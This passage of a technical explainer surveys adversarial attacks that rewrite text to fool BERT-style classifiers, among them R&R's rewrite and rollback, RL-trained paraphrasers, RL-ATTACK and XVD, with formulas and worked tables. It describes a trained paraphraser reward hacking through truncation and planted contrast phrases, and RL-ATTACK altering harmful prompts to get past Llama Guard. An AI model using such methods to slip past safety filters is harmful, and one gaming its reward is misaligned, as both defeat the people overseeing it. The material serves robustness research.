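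Two further rules address problems with redrawing one word at a time. If the attack hides only "i" in "i am", BERT will probably put "i" back, so the attack can redraw blocks of three or five words together. It also never removes the last mention of a name, though it may move the name elsewhere. This protection doesn't extend to numbers. In one rewritten report on the Eagles, a "34-to-31 victory" became a "21-to-22 victory", even though 21 to 22 is a losing score.

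### A hundred sentences and no ranking

On AG's News, Xu and colleagues run up to two rounds of 50 iterations and count 100 sampled sentences per input. The first round uses a similarity threshold of 0.98. If no sentence from that round changes the label, they run a second with a threshold of 0.95. This resembles the GAN attack's widening search radius, but with two thresholds instead of many radii.

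Their running times imply that an iteration is one pass over the sentence, in which BERT runs once for each word piece. On their graphics card, a 50-piece sentence took a third of a second per iteration, so both rounds would take about half a minute. For Yelp and IMDB, they cut each round to three iterations and saved the text every ten steps. An IMDB review averages 305 pieces, so it would still give about 90 saved versions a round, though consecutive versions differ in at most ten pieces when the attack redraws one piece at a time.

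Xu and colleagues filter the sentences that fool the victim but state no rule for ranking them. A sentence passes if its perplexity is at most λ times the original's and its embedding similarity to the original is at least ε. Adding the smallest-change rule would require no extra queries, since the attack has already tested every sentence. It is unclear how much the rule would help, because the sampling weight is higher for sentences that are similar overall, whether or not they keep the original words. On AG's News, the attack changed many more words than TextFooler did.

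The table gives the accuracy of a BERT classifier after each attack, so lower accuracy means a stronger attack. The strict filter sets λ to 2 and ε to 0.95, and the loose filter sets them to 5 and 0.90. For the two inference datasets, SNLI and MNLI, ε is 0.90 and 0.80. The AG's News figures are for redrawing one word piece at a time.

| Texts | TextFooler: strict, loose | RewritingSampler: strict, loose |
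|---|---|---|
| AG's News | 84.0%, 66.7% | 76.8%, 55.6% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 60.1%, 38.7% | 60.7%, 26.9% |
| Yelp | 49.1%, 20.3% | 23.5%, 16.6% |
| IMDB | 26.7%, 15.0% | 22.2%, 14.2% |
| SNLI | 78.4%, 49.2% | 48.4%, 40.8% |
| MNLI (matched) | 64.6%, 36.9% | 37.0%, 24.2% |

RewritingSampler did better everywhere except on Rotten Tomatoes under the strict filter, where TextFooler was slightly ahead. Its advantage was largest for inference, where it rewrote only the hypothesis. Redrawing blocks of five pieces lowered accuracy on AG's News further under the loose filter, to 49.3 per cent, but weakened the attack under the strict filter.

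Much of the gap comes from the filter. In the results that Guo and colleagues list, TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy on AG's News to 12.6 per cent. Here it left accuracy at 84 per cent, because most of its successful texts failed the conditions on perplexity and similarity. RewritingSampler works towards nearly the same similarity measure while it samples, whereas TextFooler was designed for a different one and can't try again after the filter rejects its text. The results show that TextFooler's output often scores poorly on these measures, but not that RewritingSampler would fool BERT more often without the filter.

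### A rule for accepting or refusing an edit

RewritingSampler keeps every word it draws. *Metropolis–Hastings* sampling adds a decision after each proposal, and *Generating Fluent Adversarial Examples for Natural Languages* (2020) applied it to text attacks. If π(x) measures how desirable a text is and g(x′|x) is the probability of proposing x′ from x, the attack moves to x′ with probability

α = min{1, π(x′)g(x|x′) / (π(x)g(x′|x))}.

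In that attack, π combines the sentence's probability under a language model with the victim model's probability for a wrong label. The g terms correct for proposals that are easy to make in one direction but hard to reverse. In the long run, the chain visits each text in proportion to π.

*R&R* (2021), whose name stands for "rewrite and rollback", uses a simpler decision. This attack also comes from Lei Xu and co-authors, and the rollback appeared only in the final version of the paper in October 2022. A rewrite masks a short run of words and samples new ones. The attack then gives the whole sentence u a critique score, which has the general form

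C(u) = w₁ · fluency(u) + w₂ · similarity(u, x) + w₃ · misclassification(u).

The fluency term falls when a language model finds the sentence less probable, the similarity term falls when the meaning moves away from the original x, and the misclassification term rises as the victim moves towards a wrong label. The w's are weights. The attack accepts the rewrite u′ with probability

α = min{1, exp(C(u′) − C(u))}.

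It always accepts an improvement and sometimes accepts a drop in quality, with a probability that falls quickly as the drop grows. It omits the g terms, so the chain no longer visits texts in exact proportion to their quality. This matters little to an attacker who wants one good text rather than a representative sample.

R&R runs 50 copies of the input through up to 200 rewrites each. Every ten steps, a rollback tries undoing each change, from right to left, and keeps the original words if the text still fools the victim. At the end, R&R returns the text with the best critique score. That score doesn't include the number of edits, so mainly the rollback keeps the number low.

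### One sentence through rewrite and rollback

An invented review shows both stages. The victim model gives "the acting is superb and the film moves quickly" a score of 0.93 for "positive" and switches to "negative" when that score falls below 0.50. In this example, each rewrite changes one word, and each row shows a proposed edit to the last accepted text.

| Proposed edit | Words changed | Victim's score for "positive" | Critique score | Chance of acceptance | Outcome |
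|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (original) | 0 | 0.93 | −5.3 | | |
| acting → cast | 1 | 0.93 | −5.5 | 82% | accepted |
| film → story | 2 | 0.93 | −5.2 | 100% | accepted |
| superb → passable | 3 | 0.40 | −8.2 | 5% | refused |
| quickly → briskly | 3 | 0.44 | −1.2 | 100% | accepted |

"Cast" lowers the critique score slightly, but the attack happens to accept it by chance. "Story" has no effect on the victim either, and the attack accepts it because "the story moves" reads better. "Passable" would flip the label, but it lowers similarity so much that the attack will probably reject it. "Briskly" then flips the label with three words changed: "the cast is superb and the story moves briskly".

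The rollback tries restoring the three changed words one at a time, starting from the right. Restoring "quickly" returns the victim's score to 0.93, so "briskly" stays. Restoring "film" gives 0.89, so "story" stays as well. Restoring "acting" gives 0.46, which is still negative, so the rollback keeps the original word. The result is "the acting is superb and the story moves briskly", with two of nine words changed.

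Rollback can still leave more edits than necessary. Suppose three edits flip the label, but either the third alone or the first two together would be enough. Working from right to left, the attack restores the third word first, because the other two edits still flip the label. It then cannot restore either of the other words without losing the flip, so it ends with two edits even though the third alone would have been enough.

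### Why an edit with no immediate effect can help

In the example, "story" helps the attack only after "briskly" is in the text. Suppose that replacing "superb" with "excellent" lowers the victim's score to 0.78 on its own. An attack that always chooses the largest immediate drop makes that replacement first, then adds "briskly" and finally "story", and returns three changes.

A rollback would repair that result too, since it would find that "superb" can be restored. Random acceptance helps more when reaching a good sentence requires passing through worse ones. Turning the Turkey headline from passive to active takes four replacements, and making only one or two of them leaves a broken or misleading sentence. A greedy attack would not make the first replacement, but a chain that sometimes accepts a loss of fluency can make all four. R&R also weighs misclassification against fluency and similarity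 at every step, so an edit that improves the sentence without changing the victim's output is worth keeping. It leaves room for a later edit that fools the victim but reads less well.

Ni, Sun and Liu (2024), in *Reversible Jump Attack to Textual Classifiers with Modification Reduction*, give an example in which ranking words by the effect of deleting them is misleading. In "I do not like this movie because I hate thrillers", deleting "movie", "not" or "hate" changes the victim model's output most. PWWS replaced all three and failed to flip the label, even though it had turned "do not like" into "do really like". Replacing "because" with "as" was enough to flip it, but "because" ranks eighth of ten. This is a single case chosen to illustrate their method, so it does not show how often the ranking misleads.

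### How R&R compared with other attacks

In *R&R*, Xu et al. (2022) tested the attack on five datasets and three kinds of classifier. The baselines included TextFooler and CLARE, which uses a masked language model to insert and merge words as well as replace them. Xu et al. reported gains in attack success rate of 16.2, 12.8 and 14.0 per cent over the best earlier methods for the three classifiers.

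These gains come from a long search. If all 50 copies went through 200 rewrites, the victim classifier would score 10,000 texts for one input, not counting the rollbacks, whereas TextFooler averaged 357 queries on AG's News. The classifiers also date from 2022 or earlier, and neither paper's success rates can be carried over to the larger language models now used for much of the same work.

### Rollback in other attacks

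Any attack that changes more words than necessary can use a step that restores some of the original words. TAMPERS also looks for new replacements after each word it restores, so it can remove edits that a plain rollback would have to keep.

Restoring original words is especially useful when the attacker sees only labels. *TextHacker* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) changes many words at random until the label flips, then reduces the change with a local search. It estimates each word's importance from the labels of earlier attempts. *HQA-Attack* (2024) restores the word that brings the text closest to the original in meaning, recalculates, and repeats until the label would flip back. Earlier attacks set the order of restoration at the start of each round, even though each restored word changes how much the next one will contribute.

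Ni and colleagues make the restoration random. Their attack first samples texts with a varying number of changed words, using the full Metropolis–Hastings ratio. A separate procedure called MMR then decides which edits to cancel. If deleting a word lowers the raw score of the correct label by I, MMR proposes to keep its replacement with probability

exp(I) / (1 + exp(I)).

A word with no influence (I = 0) has a 50 per cent chance of returning to the original, and a word with I = 2 has a 12 per cent chance. MMR then draws new substitutes for the words that remain changed and accepts or rejects them in a second random decision. It can also reduce the changes made by other attacks, because it needs only a finished adversarial text to start from. In the paper's text, Ni and colleagues make the final choice by selecting the successful candidate with the highest similarity, but in their pseudocode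 they select the one with the fewest modifications.

The sentence similarities in the TAMPERS paper suggest that the two rules can disagree. On IMDB, TAMPERS changed the fewest words of the four attacks compared and had the highest average similarity to the original texts. On Yelp, it again changed the fewest words, but its similarity was slightly lower than BERT-Attack's (89.1 versus 89.7 out of 100).

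## A paraphraser trained by reinforcement learning to give 48 candidates

R&R starts a new search for every input. An attacker can instead train a language model on many inputs beforehand, so that it writes adversarial paraphrases directly. *A Multi-Faceted Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues, 2022) did this with reinforcement learning, which gives each of a model's outputs a numerical reward and makes high-reward outputs more likely. *Generating Black-Box Adversarial Examples for Text Classifiers Using a Deep Reinforced Model* (Vijayaraghavan and Roy, 2019) had already used reinforcement learning to attack classifiers of film reviews and news.

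Roth and colleagues started from an existing paraphraser based on T5, a language model that turns one text into another. Unlike DILMA and GBDA, the paraphraser can insert, delete and reorder words. After training, it generates 48 paraphrases of each input, and the attack submits them all to the victim classifier. Training needs the victim's scores but not its gradients, and the final attack needs only its labels.

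The 2022 paper is a short summary without result tables, so the figures below come from the longer version that Roth and colleagues released in 2024. They attacked compressed versions of BERT and RoBERTa, one trained on Rotten Tomatoes reviews and the other on Financial PhraseBank. The latter contains sentences from financial news, labelled positive, neutral or negative according to their likely effect on a share price. The inputs had at most 32 tokens, and the test sets were small, with 359 reviews and 159 financial sentences.

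### A reward that depends on five constraints

The reward for a candidate is

r = max(0, min(α, ηδV)).

For a candidate that meets all the constraints, δV is the fall in the victim's score for the correct label. The multiplier η is 35, and α limits the reward to 10. A candidate that breaks any constraint gets a reward of 0, however much it lowers the score. The five constraints are:

- a model trained to recognise acceptable English gives the candidate a score of at least 0.5;
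- the sentence embeddings of the candidate and the original have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8;
- an inference model gives a probability of at most 0.2 that the two texts contradict each other;
- their lengths differ by at most 30 characters;
- the candidate does not add a linking contrast phrase, such as an opening "although" with a closing "nonetheless".

Suppose the victim model gives "this film is a quiet delight" a score of 0.94 for "positive" and switches its label to "negative" when that score falls below 0.50. Four candidates with invented scores would earn the following rewards.

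| Candidate | Score for "positive" | 35 × fall in score | Meets the constraints | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| this movie is a quiet delight | 0.80 | 4.9 | yes | 4.9 |
| this movie is a quiet joy | 0.60 | 11.9 | yes | 10 |
| this movie is a gentle joy | 0.40 | 18.9 | yes | 10 |
| this film is not a quiet delight | 0.04 | 31.5 | no | 0 |

The negation lowers the score most but gets no reward because it contradicts the original. R&R's critique score, by contrast, is a weighted sum, so a large enough gain in misclassification can make up for a loss of meaning. The constraints here are only thresholds, though, so raising a candidate's similarity from 0.81 to 0.99 does not increase its reward. The reward also has no term for the number of changed words.

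It doesn't directly reward a flip either. The second and third candidates both earn 10, although only the third changes the label. The reward reaches its limit when the score falls by about 0.29, which is often too little to flip a confident prediction. A candidate that lowers the score from 0.55 to 0.45 flips the label but earns only 3.5.

### From reward to training step

Roth and colleagues use REINFORCE, one of the simplest methods for training a model on rewards. In outline, the loss for one paraphrase x′ of an input x is

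L = −(r − βD − b) · log p(x′|x),

where p(x′|x) is the probability that the model writes x′, b is a baseline and βD is a penalty for drifting from the original paraphraser. If the bracket is positive, training makes x′ more probable. If it is negative, training makes x′ less probable.

The baseline is the average reward of the paraphrases that the model wrote for the same input when it was last evaluated. If this average is 4 for the film review and we ignore the drift penalty, the bracket is 10 − 4 = 6 for "this movie is a gentle joy" and 0 − 4 = −4 for the negation. Without a baseline, the negation's bracket would be 0, so the model would learn nothing from it. A separate baseline for each input also limits the influence of easy inputs. If nearly every paraphrase of a review already earns 10, another 10 hardly changes the model.

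The drift penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. In its simplest form, D is the log probability of the paraphrase under the trained model minus its log probability under the original model. If the trained model is about 150 times as likely as the original to write "this movie is a gentle joy", D is about 5. With β set to 0.4, the penalty is 2, and the bracket falls from 6 to 4. The penalty makes the model less likely to abandon ordinary paraphrasing for a few phrases that happen to fool the victim.

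In each round of training, the model uses nucleus sampling to write one paraphrase of every training text. Roth and colleagues then have it write a full set of paraphrases for each validation text, and they stop training once the success rate falls below its running median. The 2022 paper describes stopping based on test results, which would inflate those results, but the 2024 version uses separate validation data.

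### Four ways to generate the candidates

An attack succeeds if at least one of the 48 candidates meets the constraints and fools the victim. Roth and colleagues compared nucleus sampling, beam search, and diverse beam search with six groups ("low diversity") or 48 ("high diversity"). They also trained at temperatures of 0.85 and 1.15. The table gives the success rates of the original paraphraser and of the models trained at each temperature.

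| Texts and model | Sampling | Beam search | Low-diversity beam search | High-diversity beam search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes, original model | 30.6% | 14.5% | 20.6% | 24.5% |
| Rotten Tomatoes, trained at 0.85 | 41.8% | 85.5% | 43.2% | 66.0% |
| Rotten Tomatoes, trained at 1.15 | 46.8% | 85.5% | 57.7% | 37.3% |
| Financial PhraseBank, original model | 20.8% | 11.3% | 13.2% | 21.4% |
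| Financial PhraseBank, trained at 0.85 | 72.3% | 82.4% | 79.3% | 76.1% |
| Financial PhraseBank, trained at 1.15 | 83.6% | 88.1% | 79.9% | 77.4% |

Training raised the success rate in every condition. Beam search was the worst method for the original paraphraser and the best for the trained one. It returns a model's most probable outputs, which for the original paraphraser are near-copies of the input. Training makes texts that fool the victim more probable, so beam search returns more of them.

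These figures show what the method can achieve rather than its typical performance. Roth and colleagues trained three models for each condition from different random seeds and reported the one that did best on the validation data. They say results varied substantially between seeds.

The text of the 2024 paper gives beam search success rates of 61.9 per cent on Rotten Tomatoes and 82.0 per cent on Financial PhraseBank, both lower than in its tables. These may be averages over seeds or remnants of an earlier draft. The text also ranks low-diversity beam search second, but in the table it is behind high-diversity beam search on Rotten Tomatoes and behind sampling on Financial PhraseBank. The bibliographic index dblp lists the paper as a preprint, so peer reviewers may not have seen these discrepancies.

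Many of the 48 candidates can be duplicates. For the financial sentence "In addition, the company will reduce a maximum of ten jobs", sampling from the trained model gave only four different texts. In three, the company "has succeeded in" reducing, decreasing or cutting the jobs, and the fourth was the first with a space missing. Roth and colleagues suggest that training concentrates the probability on fewer and fewer words.

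Roth and colleagues measured variety by grouping the candidates for each input by the similarity of their sentence embeddings and counting the groups. Low-diversity beam search gave the most groups and sampling the fewest. High-diversity beam search gave fewer than the low-diversity version because many of its candidates were degenerate and fell into the same group, and its text was the least fluent. They conclude that low-diversity beam search offers the best balance of success, variety and fluency. On Rotten Tomatoes, however, its best success rate was 28 percentage points below that of ordinary beam search.

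### Success rates and queries compared with word-level attacks

Roth and colleagues compared their best model for each dataset with nine word-editing attacks under the same constraints. The table shows four of these. BAE-R takes replacement words from a masked language model, and IGA combines synonyms with a genetic algorithm. The strongest attack uses beam search to replace, add and delete words. Each cell gives the success rate and the average number of queries.

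| Attack | Rotten Tomatoes | Financial PhraseBank |
|---|---|---|
| Trained paraphraser | 85.5%, 48 queries | 88.1%, 48 queries |
| TextFooler, same constraints | 67.7%, 52 queries | 50.9%, 72 queries |
| BAE-R | 65.2%, 53 queries | 60.4%, 76 queries |
| IGA | 86.9%, 512 queries | 76.1%, 860 queries |
| Strongest word-level search | 93.9%, 976 queries | 91.2%, 1,331 queries |

With about 50 queries, the trained paraphraser succeeded much more often than TextFooler or BAE-R. Roth and colleagues describe its success rate as similar to that of the strongest attack, a word-level search. This is fair for Financial PhraseBank, where the two differ by about five sentences. On Rotten Tomatoes, the paraphraser failed on 14.5 per cent of the reviews and the strongest attack on 6.1 per cent, so an attacker who can make nearly 1,000 queries per review would do better with the word-level search.

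The count of 48 excludes the queries used in training. It is also fixed, whereas the other attacks stop when they succeed. An attacker who needs only one successful text could submit the paraphrases one at a time and would often need far fewer than 48.

On average, 19.6 of the 48 candidates succeeded on Rotten Tomatoes and 27.6 on Financial PhraseBank. The successes on Rotten Tomatoes cannot be spread evenly over the reviews, because all 48 candidates failed for about one review in seven. That would be almost impossible if each candidate had an independent 41 per cent chance of success.

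In a third experiment, Roth and colleagues averaged the results over three seeds, which avoids the problem of choosing the best one. They used TREC, a set of questions classified by the type of answer they require, such as a person or a place. Against a BERT classifier, the trained paraphraser succeeded on 95.8 per cent of the questions, compared with 42.2 per cent for the original paraphraser. But BAE-R reached 88.5 per cent with 32 queries, and the strongest word-level search reached 91.2 per cent with 150. The trained paraphraser's lead over word-level attacks that use few queries was much smaller here than on the sentiment datasets.

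In one TREC example, changing "Where does one find Rider College?" to "How does one find Rider College?" changed the classifier's label from location to abbreviation. Abbreviation is wrong for both questions, but the new question may call for directions instead of a place, so its correct label is no longer clear. The edit replaces a single word, which a greedy attack could also have done.

### Many successful candidates and no selection rule

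Roth and colleagues need only one valid candidate for an attack to succeed, so they never have to choose among the successful ones. Their attack does not look for the smallest change, and they do not report word edit distances or perturbation rates. An attacker could still choose the successful candidate with the smallest change.

The 2022 paper prints several successful rewrites of the same sentence, which show what such a rule would do. One original is "Elsewhere, the tendency is towards more developed packaging than before." The victim labelled it negative but labelled three rewrites neutral. Ignoring punctuation, the word edit distances are:

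- 4 for "Elsewhere the tendency is to favour more developed packaging than the previous";
- 2 for the version with "trend" and "toward" in place of "tendency" and "towards";
- 1 for the version that only replaces "tendency" with "trend".

The smallest-change rule would return the third, which is also the best of the three. It keeps the meaning and reads naturally, while the first ends awkwardly.

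The rule is less helpful for "The net sales decreased to EUR 49.8 million from EUR 59.9 million." All six published rewrites replace "decreased" with "were limited", which takes two edits. Some also drop "The" or shorten the final figure, in three cases from "EUR 59.9 million" to "EUR 59". The smallest edit distance, ignoring capitals, is 3. One rewrite reaches it by dropping "The" and another by dropping the final "million". Dropping "The" is harmless, but dropping "million" damages a financial figure, so an attacker would need a second criterion, such as sentence similarity, to choose between them.

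### How the paraphraser exploited its reward

Training makes any rewrite that earns a reward more common, including rewrites the designers didn't want, which is known as reward hacking. Roth and colleagues repeatedly revised the reward to prevent this. They illustrate what they saw during training with variations on the review "safe conduct, however ambitious and well-intentioned, fails to hit the entertainment bull's-eye".

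Truncation is the simplest exploit. Cutting the review off after "well-intentioned" removes the criticism and leaves the praise. The model also reduced some reviews to two words, such as "safe conduct". A shortened text doesn't have to contradict the original, so a check for contradictions may not catch it. Roth and colleagues added the length limit to prevent very short outputs.

This limit would reject the cut after "well-intentioned", which removes 43 characters, but it allows the same kind of cut in short texts. Shortening "this film is a quiet delight" to "this film is quiet" removes the praise by deleting only ten characters. Whether that candidate passes then depends mainly on the similarity threshold.

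Another exploit was to put "although" at the start of the review and "nonetheless" at the end. The added words don't describe the film, but sentiment classifiers may have learned that such words often signal a change of opinion. Roth and colleagues added a constraint against these phrases too.

The model also padded texts with repeated words, switched a few words into French, inserted phone numbers and wrote double negatives. Roth and colleagues added no constraints against these, so only the general checks on language, meaning and length could reject them. Adding the same phone number twice, as in their example, lengthens the text by 26 characters, which is within the length limit.

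The trained model still added contrasts despite the constraint on contrast phrases. For a negative review that mentions "unlikable characters" and "quirky hipness", Roth and colleagues print eight of the model's beam-search candidates. All eight end with "but there is something" or a cut-off version of it. The phrase implies some merit that the review never mentions, and adds few enough characters to pass the length check.

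In such a set, a smallest-change rule can select the candidate with the fewest other edits, but it cannot remove a phrase that all the candidates share. A rollback like R&R's could at least test whether the phrase is necessary, if it also handled insertions.

Roth and colleagues observe that phrases of this kind recur across inputs, because the model learns during training which ones affect sentiment in general. In the financial sentences, many rewrites say that a company "will benefit" from job cuts or "see success" in making them, which an investor might well consider positive. In a small test on Financial PhraseBank, human judges found that only 59 per cent of the trained model's adversarial examples kept the correct label, so the success rates above include many texts that are not strictly adversarial examples.

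### RL-ATTACK: learning the replacement words only

*RL-ATTACK* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also trains an attacker with reinforcement learning, but this attacker replaces individual tokens instead of writing whole paraphrases. It is a copy of BERT that gives every token in the vocabulary a probability at each position. Training adjusts only about 0.6 million of its 109.5 million parameters, in the layer that turns BERT's internal representation into these probabilities.

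During training, the attack picks positions at random, draws replacement tokens for them and submits the altered text to the victim. The reward is

r = α · (fall in the correct label's score) + (1 − α) · (sentence similarity).

In this formula, α is a weight between 0 and 1, not the upper limit from Roth and colleagues' reward. Chen and colleagues set it to 1 for their main results, which removes the similarity term, so the attacker learns which tokens lower the victim's score but gets no reward for preserving the meaning.

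The attack ranks the tokens as TextFooler does, rather than learning where to make the changes. It then takes the 40 most probable replacements for each of the top three tokens and tests them greedily until the label flips or the queries run out. The learned part replaces TextFooler's synonym list, while the search remains much the same.

Chen and colleagues tested RL-ATTACK on BERT classifiers for natural language inference, changing only the hypothesis. Each cell gives the classifier's accuracy after the attack, the average number of queries and the perturbation rate. The second column shows the same attack with an untrained copy of BERT.

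| Texts | RL-ATTACK | Untrained BERT | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 2.0%, 13, 5.1% | 5.7%, 18, 6.0% | 4.0%, 60, 18.5% | 5.7%, 16, 12.4% |
| MNLI (matched) | 0.9%, 15, 3.2% | 3.0%, 14, 4.5% | 9.6%, 78, 15.2% | 7.9%, 19, 8.8% |
| MNLI (mismatched) | 0.8%, 16, 3.0% | 2.1%, 32, 4.2% | 8.3%, 86, 14.6% | 7.0%, 24, 4.6% |

RL-ATTACK left the attacked model with the lowest accuracy in all three tests, using 13 to 16 queries per example. Even without training, it did better than TextFooler on both MNLI tests and matched BERT-Attack on SNLI. Training improved the results further, but most of the attack's strength comes from letting BERT propose almost any token as a replacement.

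The perturbation rates of 3.0 to 5.1 per cent may not be comparable with the others. An attack has to change at least one token, so a rate of 5.1 per cent requires a text of at least about 20 tokens. The hypothesis in Chen and colleagues' published example has eight words, so changing one would give a rate of 12.5 per cent. Their rate probably also counts the premise, which the attack doesn't change. If the rates for TextFooler and BERT-Attack count only the hypothesis, much of the apparent difference comes from how the rate is calculated.

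In the published example, the premise is that Bin Ladin's agenda stood out in a network, and the hypothesis is that it stood out "among those people". RL-ATTACK replaced the hypothesis's final full stop with the letter "g", making the last word "peopleg". The prediction changed from entailment with 92 per cent confidence to neutral with 58 per cent. A reader would take this for a typing error and understand the sentence as before, so the correct label does not change. But the result is not fluent English, and Roth and colleagues' check for acceptable language might well have rejected it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their attack has no constraint on grammar.

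They also used the attack to alter harmful requests to chatbots, after training it on Llama Guard, a classifier that flags unsafe prompts. Llama Guard also judged the chatbots' answers. With the trained attack, 11.5 per cent of GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers remained safe, compared with 15.5 per cent with the untrained attack. The newer GPT-5.4-mini resisted much better, with 92.6 per cent of its answers remaining safe under the trained attack and 97.7 per cent under the untrained one.

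For this task, Chen and colleagues compared 99 training configurations, with α ranging from 0 to 1, and found no consistent advantage for any value of α. At α = 0, the reward depends only on similarity, not on the victim's scores. If that setting works about as well as the others, the attacker may learn little about the particular victim. However, the comparison used only 50 prompts and could easily have missed a modest effect.

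## XVD: a paraphraser trained with the classifier's gradients

The reinforcement-learning attack trains its paraphraser with a single reward for each finished text, so the paraphraser gets no feedback on individual words. *XVD* (Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues, 2024) also starts from a T5 paraphraser but trains it with the victim classifier's gradients. These give separate feedback on each token, and training therefore requires white-box access to the victim. The finished attack needs no gradients, though it still uses the victim's scores to choose among the paraphrases.

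### Soft tokens and the mapping between vocabularies

Like GBDA, XVD gives the victim a Gumbel-softmax blend of tokens instead of real words during training. For a text of T positions, the paraphraser's probabilities form a matrix P with T rows and one column per token. The input to the victim is

W = P M E,

where each row of E is the vector that the victim uses for one of its own tokens. M translates between the two vocabularies, which is necessary because T5 and the victims split text differently.

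Earlier attacks of this type avoided the problem. *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification* (2021) connects a generator to a classifier through Gumbel-softmax samples, but according to Roth and colleagues it works only if both models share a vocabulary. Another attack restricted the generator to tokens that all the models shared. Doing the same here would leave about 11,000 of T5's 32,100 tokens.

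The mapping follows four rules:

- special tokens, such as the one for padding, map to their counterparts or to the victim's "unknown" token;
- a token that starts a word maps to the identical token in the victim's vocabulary (about 9,000 cases);
- a token that continues a word does the same (about 2,000 cases);
- the victim's tokeniser splits each of the remaining 22,000 or so into pieces, which get equal shares.

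Suppose the paraphraser is choosing the last word of "this film is a quiet …" and gives "joy" a probability of 0.6, "treat" 0.1 and "delight" 0.3. Suppose also that the victim has no token for "delight" and splits it into "de" and "light". M then has these three rows:

| | joy | treat | de | light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| joy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| treat | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| delight | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

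Multiplying the probabilities by M gives 0.6 for "joy", 0.1 for "treat" and 0.15 each for "de" and "light". If the victim's vectors for these four tokens are (1, 0.2), (0.6, 0.4), (0, 0.6) and (0.4, −0.2), their weighted sum is (0.72, 0.22). The victim receives this vector in place of a word.

The blend puts "de" and "light" in one position, but they take up two positions, in order, when the victim processes the real word "delight". The victim's input in training therefore differs from its input in the attack for about two-thirds of the paraphraser's vocabulary. The full matrix would have 980 million entries, but nearly all are zero, so Roth and colleagues store only the nonzero ones.

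### The five terms of the loss

A separate M connects the paraphraser to each of two further models, one for sentence similarity and one for entailment. Training updates only the paraphraser. The loss combines five terms:

- the victim score is the fall in the victim's probability for the correct label;
- the similarity score is the cosine similarity between the sentence embeddings of the original and the paraphrase;
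- the entailment score is the probability that the original implies the paraphrase;
- the drift penalty is the KL divergence from the untrained paraphraser, divided by the length of the text;
- the diversity penalty is the average similarity between the paraphrases of different inputs in the same training batch.

The last term keeps the paraphraser from generating nearly the same sentence for every input, but it doesn't make the candidates for a single input more varied.

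The first three terms count only while a score is below a threshold, and the drift penalty counts only above one. In effect, training raises each score to its threshold and then stops raising it, because the slope is positive below the threshold and zero above it. The formula as written also drops a score to zero once it passes its threshold, but that drop does not affect the gradient, so training does not penalize high scores.

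An earlier version of *XVD* uses lenient thresholds of 0.3 for similarity and 0.4 for entailment, whereas the reinforcement-learning attack required a similarity of 0.8. The weights also favour fooling the victim classifier over preserving meaning, at 20 for the victim score, 3.5 for similarity and 0.5 for entailment.

Choosing when to stop training is the main way to limit the damage. Roth and colleagues regularly generate eight paraphrases for each validation text and measure the share of texts for which at least one paraphrase passes all the thresholds. They stop training when this share no longer improves, or after 12 hours.

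### Choosing the best paraphrase instead of the smallest change

The trained paraphraser writes 32 candidates for each input by diverse beam search. XVD returns a single text, chosen as follows:

1. Compute a quality score for each candidate: similarity + entailment − drift.
2. Keep the candidates that flip the victim's label.
3. Of these, return the one with the highest quality score among those that pass all the thresholds.
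4. If none passes, return the candidate with the highest quality score anyway.

Roth and colleagues don't say whether the fallback considers only candidates that flip the label. Considering others would make little sense, because the fallback could then return a text that doesn't flip the label even when another candidate does.

The fallback may be common when there are many classes. To pass the victim threshold, a candidate must lower the correct label's probability by more than 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of classes. The threshold is 0.5 for two classes and 0.83 for six. If a six-class victim gives the correct label a probability of 0.80 on the original text, no candidate can pass.

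XVD's quality score doesn't count changed words, so its choice can be the opposite of DILMA's. In an example with invented scores, three candidates for "this film is a quiet delight" all flip the label and pass the victim threshold.

| Candidate | Word edit distance | Similarity | Entailment | Drift | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| this film is not a quiet delight | 1 | 0.75 | 0.01 | 0.90 | −0.14 |
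| this film is a quiet diversion | 1 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| a quiet delight of a film | 6 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.30 | 1.62 |

A smallest-change rule would return one of the first two candidates, a negation or a much weaker compliment. XVD rejects the negation because its entailment score is below 0.4, and returns the third candidate, which keeps the meaning but has the largest edit distance. However, the three parts of the score are on different scales. Similarity and entailment together add at most 2, while drift can reach 4.5 before a candidate fails the drift threshold, so drift can outweigh both measures of meaning.

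Real output shows the same contrast. In the earlier version, XVD rewrote "Get two birds stoned at one time" as "At the same time get two birds stoned", which changed the victim's label from neutral to offensive. The meaning is almost the same, but the word edit distance is 7, equal to the number of words in the original. For the question "What is the atomic weight of silver?", BERT-Attack changed only "weight" to "composition", so the question no longer asks for a number. XVD replaced "What is" with "Tell me", which takes two edits but is the better attack because the question's correct label stays the same.

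### SCPN: paraphrases with a prescribed sentence structure

Roth and colleagues compared XVD with TextFooler, BERT-Attack, the GAN attack and an older paraphraser, SCPN. Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues built SCPN to change a sentence's structure more than its vocabulary (*Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks*, 2018).

SCPN was trained on over 50 million sentence pairs, each an English sentence and a machine translation of its Czech counterpart into English. A parser identified the grammatical structure of both sentences, and SCPN learned to produce one sentence given its structure and the other sentence. An attacker specifies only the top two levels of the structure, called a template. For "She drove home", the template is a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase. One network expands the template into a full structure, and a second writes the paraphrase.

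Given a template that starts with a prepositional phrase, SCPN changed "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" to "in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure". This flipped a sentiment classifier's label, although nearly every word stayed the same. Forcing a sentence into an unsuitable template can produce nonsense, so Iyyer and colleagues discard paraphrases whose word overlap or embedding similarity with the original is too low.

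SCPN generates paraphrases without feedback from the classifier it attacks. With ten random templates per sentence, it still found at least one paraphrase that changed the classifier's label for 41.8 per cent of the SST-2 reviews, compared with 20.2 per cent for the ten most probable results of ordinary back-translation. Human judges agreed with the original label for 77.1 per cent of a sample of 100 successful paraphrases. Adding SCPN's paraphrases to the classifier's training data reduced the share of reviews whose label could be changed to 31.4 per cent without lowering the classifier's accuracy, but the test used the same templates as the training paraphrases.

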